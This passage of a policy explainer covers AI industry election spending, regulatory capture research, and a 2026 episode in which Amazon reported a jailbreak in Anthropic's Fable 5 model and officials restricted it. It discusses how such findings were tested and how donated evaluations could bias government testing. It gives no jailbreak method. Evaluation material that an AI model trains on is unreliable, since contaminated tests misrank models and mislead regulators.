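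Super PACs can also make themselves look powerful by spending on candidates who are almost certain to win. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Money for a safe candidate may still buy goodwill, but it probably doesn't change who sits in Congress.

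Both networks tell their supporters that AI does or doesn't move votes, depending on which claim suits them. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as their most important issue. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Both figures can be right, because an issue can influence voters without being their top concern. Neither is evidence that voters have a view on how the NSA should test models. The clearest vote on AI was over data centers, which communities opposed in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

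### Advertising

Advertising overlaps with election spending, so adding the two would count some money twice. When a super PAC pays for an advertisement that supports or attacks a candidate, it reports the cost as election spending. In Kansas, for example, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement praising AI and warning that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. White lists the advertisement as part of the $81,000 in AI money that supported Senator Roger Marshall, who lost.

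A company that advertises its own products, or promotes AI in general without mentioning a candidate, often doesn't have to report the cost as lobbying or election spending, so there is no reliable total for what the industry spends on persuading the public.

### What the election could change

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. That reserve may give the network some of its influence, because members of Congress considering an AI bill have to wonder whether the money will be spent against them.

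The change of majority may affect federal decisions sooner. Before the election, Representative Greg Casar said Democrats would bring AI chief executives before Congress if they won the House. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, its members could ask who called the White House in June and what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google changed in the framework, and unlike the civil-society groups, they can issue subpoenas.

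## Telling useful expertise from undue influence

Without help from the companies that build frontier models, officials can't assess the models well and may miss a danger. The companies have the unreleased models and the records of misuse, and they employ many of the experts who know how to test the models. But they also gain or lose money depending on the result, so officials who rely on them may get a biased assessment.

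In June 2026, both detailed technical findings about the jailbreak came from companies with a stake in the decision. Amazon found the jailbreak, and Anthropic tested how serious it was.

### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body serves the firms it oversees at the public's expense. In 1971, the economist George Stigler described the classic form, in which established companies obtain strict rules that keep out new competitors. Later researchers also count rules that are too weak or that officials don't enforce.

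In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as regulatory capture if it both harms the public interest and results from industry influence. A bad policy that officials devised themselves is therefore not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for a good one. This test is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. Their 17 interviews with policy experts produced 14 different goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews.

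Companies can influence policy by setting the agenda, which means shaping the questions officials ask. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they know more than officials. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that large technology companies often promote their own practices as "best practices", knowing that smaller competitors will struggle to follow them. The developers who drafted the jailbreak severity scale also had a chance to set the agenda, because they helped define "severe" before officials had their own definition.

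Companies can also control information by withholding it or publishing only favourable examples. They can fund research, and can benefit without changing anyone's mind by supporting academics who already agree with them. They can also hire officials or send their own staff into government, a practice known as the revolving door. For example, a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

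People also use accusations of capture as a political weapon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser, has accused Anthropic of seeking capture through fear-mongering. The accusation describes Stigler's version of capture, in which a large developer frightens officials into passing rules that its rivals can't afford to follow. In June, however, officials' fears about Anthropic's models led them to restrict Anthropic.

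### What researchers have found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. No interviewee then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

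Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US AI policy. They worried more about weak rules than about strict rules that protect large companies. The counts reflect what these experts believed was important, not how much any method changed a policy. Showing people a list may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before the federal government had a review process for frontier models.

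Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture and searched 100 news articles for them, finding 249 instances. Two people read each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels.

The results also depended heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection they had put together, but in only 3% of 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and their list is most useful as a set of things to look for. One item on it, companies disregarding existing laws, is often wrongdoing but doesn't show that a company influenced its regulator.

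Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 comments that people and organisations sent to federal agencies about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil-society groups had more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. This is the opposite of the pattern to expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone.

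This is reassuring about public comments, but a company with direct access to the White House has less need to write a well-referenced one. Businesses may also persuade officials without citing much. Tran and colleagues review earlier research which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, so a mention in a rule is poor evidence that a comment changed it.

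### What would be good evidence of influence

Spending does not prove influence, because donors also give money to politicians who already agree with them, and companies may spend heavily on a fight they are losing. Campaign groups often infer influence from spending anyway. Campaign Legal Center writes of large industries that "The corporations tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". Some of the money also goes to subjects other than AI. Dinesh reports in *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper, that only seven of the 108 bills on which Amazon reported lobbying in 2024 had AI or a related term in the title.

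Successive drafts of a policy are better evidence, especially with a log of who met officials between drafts. Without the log, an outsider can't tell whether a company asked for a change before or after officials decided to make it.

Researchers can also compare what companies requested with what they got. A match is stronger evidence of influence if the policy was unlikely without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a requested clause has a 95% chance of appearing if the company has influence. If it has an 80% chance without influence, its appearance is very weak evidence of influence. If it has only a 5% chance without influence, it is 19 times as likely to appear with influence as without.

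The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 suits this method because officials asked for comments before writing it and published them. Karakanta and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns. *AI in every home*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, examined comments from 755 organisations. The plan promised the spending on AI education and on energy for data centres that many of them had asked for, but left out the national privacy law and limits on high-risk uses of AI that many had also requested. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright, which the plan did not mention.

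These matches could reflect a shared outlook instead of influence. President Trump had promised to remove barriers to American AI in January, before officials asked for comments. Matches on specific requests are stronger evidence of influence. Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act, and the plan called for officials to explore one. Officials may have had the same idea independently, but Meta's comment is a plausible source.

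Dinesh argues that such matches can't be coincidence because the law requires agencies to consider comments, but that duty applies to binding rules, and the Action Plan was not one. He also notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta asked for looser export controls, while the plan called for stricter enforcement. However, the Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it would scrap the Biden-era rule that Google and OpenAI had criticised, so the companies lost less than the plan suggests. A fair comparison has to include decisions made before and after the main document.

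### Amazon's interests in June

Amazon had several interests in what happened to Fable 5, which gave it reasons to act in different ways. It was a major investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* notes that Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon's own chips. Amazon also develops competing models, such as its Nova family, and sells cloud services to the government.

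| Amazon's interest | What it predicts | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Tell Anthropic quietly and avoid a shutdown | Amazon told Anthropic promptly, but also told officials |
| Cloud host | The same, unless Amazon feared blame for an attack run on its servers | Amazon has not explained its reasons |
| Rival developer | Go to officials and describe the danger as special to Anthropic | Amazon's chief executive reportedly said all frontier models were a concern |
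| Government supplier | Answer officials' questions and warn them early | An unnamed source told Politico that officials had asked for feedback |

Amazon's behaviour is most consistent with that of a government supplier, though a wish to prevent attacks would also explain it. The evidence that Amazon wasn't plotting to hurt a rival is fairly good but not conclusive, because the account of what its chief executive said comes from people familiar with the company, and because a warning about all frontier models would mostly have hurt competitors if Amazon's own models were less capable than the leading ones.

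It would help to know whether officials asked for the test, which Nolan describes as unclear. It would also help to know whether Amazon tried the same prompts on its own models and whether it asked the government to do anything in particular.

To judge Amazon's finding, officials needed someone without a stake to repeat the test. They didn't need to settle Amazon's motives, since a company with bad motives can still report a real flaw. Anthropic had the opposite interest. Katie Moussouris may well have been right in her outside review, but she did it at Anthropic's request, according to The Decoder.

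### When help becomes dependence

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised government testers staff and computing power. It also said it would create dedicated teams for shared government priorities, and offered to contribute evaluations and tools that the government could use on other companies' models.

The government had just shown that it could shut down Anthropic's best products, so Anthropic was in a weak bargaining position. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) quotes White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who wrote that government and industry had "worked together in a way we have never seen before". Such close cooperation could mean that officials control the company, that the company influences officials, or both.

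One way to check whether testers depend on a company is to ask what they could still do without its help. Computing power is fairly easy to replace, since a successful run on AISI's hardest network typically cost under $500. Skilled staff are harder to replace, since AISI's own staff spent five months building that network. Access to an unreleased model is impossible to replace, because only the developer has the model. Public money can therefore reduce testers' dependence on a developer but can't end it.

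Donated tests are riskier than donated computing power because the donor knows the questions and could train on them, even by accident. Tools that Anthropic built around Claude might also get more out of Claude than out of rival models. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this would make Claude look more dangerous and rival models look safer than they are. The bias wouldn't necessarily favour Anthropic, but officials would still get a wrong ranking.

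Government testers can reasonably use company staff to explain how a model works and fix technical problems. They become dependent when the company also chooses the tests, interprets the results or can stop publication. A sensible safeguard is to use donated tests only alongside the government's own, and to have a second developer or an independent evaluator check any donated tool before using it on competitors' models.

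### The case for and against industry input

Companies often know things that would improve a decision. Security companies helped show that the 2015 proposal on intrusion software would have restricted defenders. Tran and colleagues also cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Amazon found the June jailbreak, and no government tester has said that it found it earlier.

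Officials could also lose information by treating companies too harshly. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the June order might discourage developers from being open with the government about their models.

The case against relying on companies' expertise is that their useful facts usually come mixed with advocacy. The former staffer in Wei and colleagues' study recalled a cryptocurrency exchange whose experts gave Congress "genuinely helpful information" together with points that suited the company. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies support AI regulation in public but much less so in private. The companies with the best access also may not speak for smaller and open-source developers. Stan reported that the White House largely left those developers out of its August preview of the review framework.

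Industry input is most useful on factual questions that others can check, such as how long a test takes or which other models can reproduce a finding. Companies have no special authority on the question of how much risk the public should accept. Deciding how long the government's review should last involves both kinds of question. Developers can say how much a month's delay would cost them, but officials have to decide whether the extra safety is worth that cost.

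### A procedure for officials

Officials could get most of the benefit of industry's knowledge, and limit the bias, with six measures. Current US law covers parts of each.

| Measure | What federal law and orders require | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Declared interests | Many officials must disclose their finances, and most can't work on matters that affect their own money without a waiver | A company that reports on a rival has no general duty to declare its stake |
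| Logged contacts | Registered lobbyists' employers or firms report topics and agencies every quarter. The White House budget office publishes its meetings with outsiders about draft rules it reviews | Individual calls and meetings about executive orders or export directives |
| Written submissions | Agencies must take and consider comments on most binding rules. Official advisory committees must usually meet in public | Executive orders, most export controls and voluntary frameworks. Officials can also avoid the committee rules by asking each company for its own views |
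| Independent repeat of a company's finding | Executive Order 14303 tells agencies to rely on reproducible, transparent science | No general rule makes officials repeat a finding before they act on it |
| Public funding for testers | Agencies generally can't accept free services, but federal laboratories can take staff, equipment and money from companies under research agreements | Any guaranteed budget for testing AI models |
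| Cooling-off periods | Former officials can never represent a company to the government on a specific case they worked on. Senior ones can't lobby their old agency for at least a year | They can usually take a job with a developer at once and advise it behind the scenes |

Declarations and logs would take little work. Amazon could have listed its investment, its cloud business and its own models on one page, and officials could have written a short note after each call. The notes could be published a few weeks later, because publishing them immediately might reveal an unfixed flaw.

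Independently repeating the test would probably have made the most difference in June. CAISI could have tried Amazon's prompts on Amazon's own models as well as on Anthropic's. In a real emergency, officials could restrict a model first and repeat the test over the next few days. They should also independently repeat tests behind a developer's reassuring findings about itself, including Anthropic's retest.

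Public funding should cover permanent staff as well as computing power, because an agency with computers but no experts would still have to borrow people from the companies it tests.

Cooling-off periods are harder to design. The government and AI developers compete for the same specialists, and someone who couldn't work for a developer for two years after leaving government might never join it. A narrower rule could let former testers take such jobs but bar them from working on government reviews of their new employer for a year. Federal ethics rules already set a similar limit for new officials, generally keeping them off specific cases involving a former employer for a year. But an agency can grant exceptions, and the rule usually doesn't cover policies that affect the whole industry.
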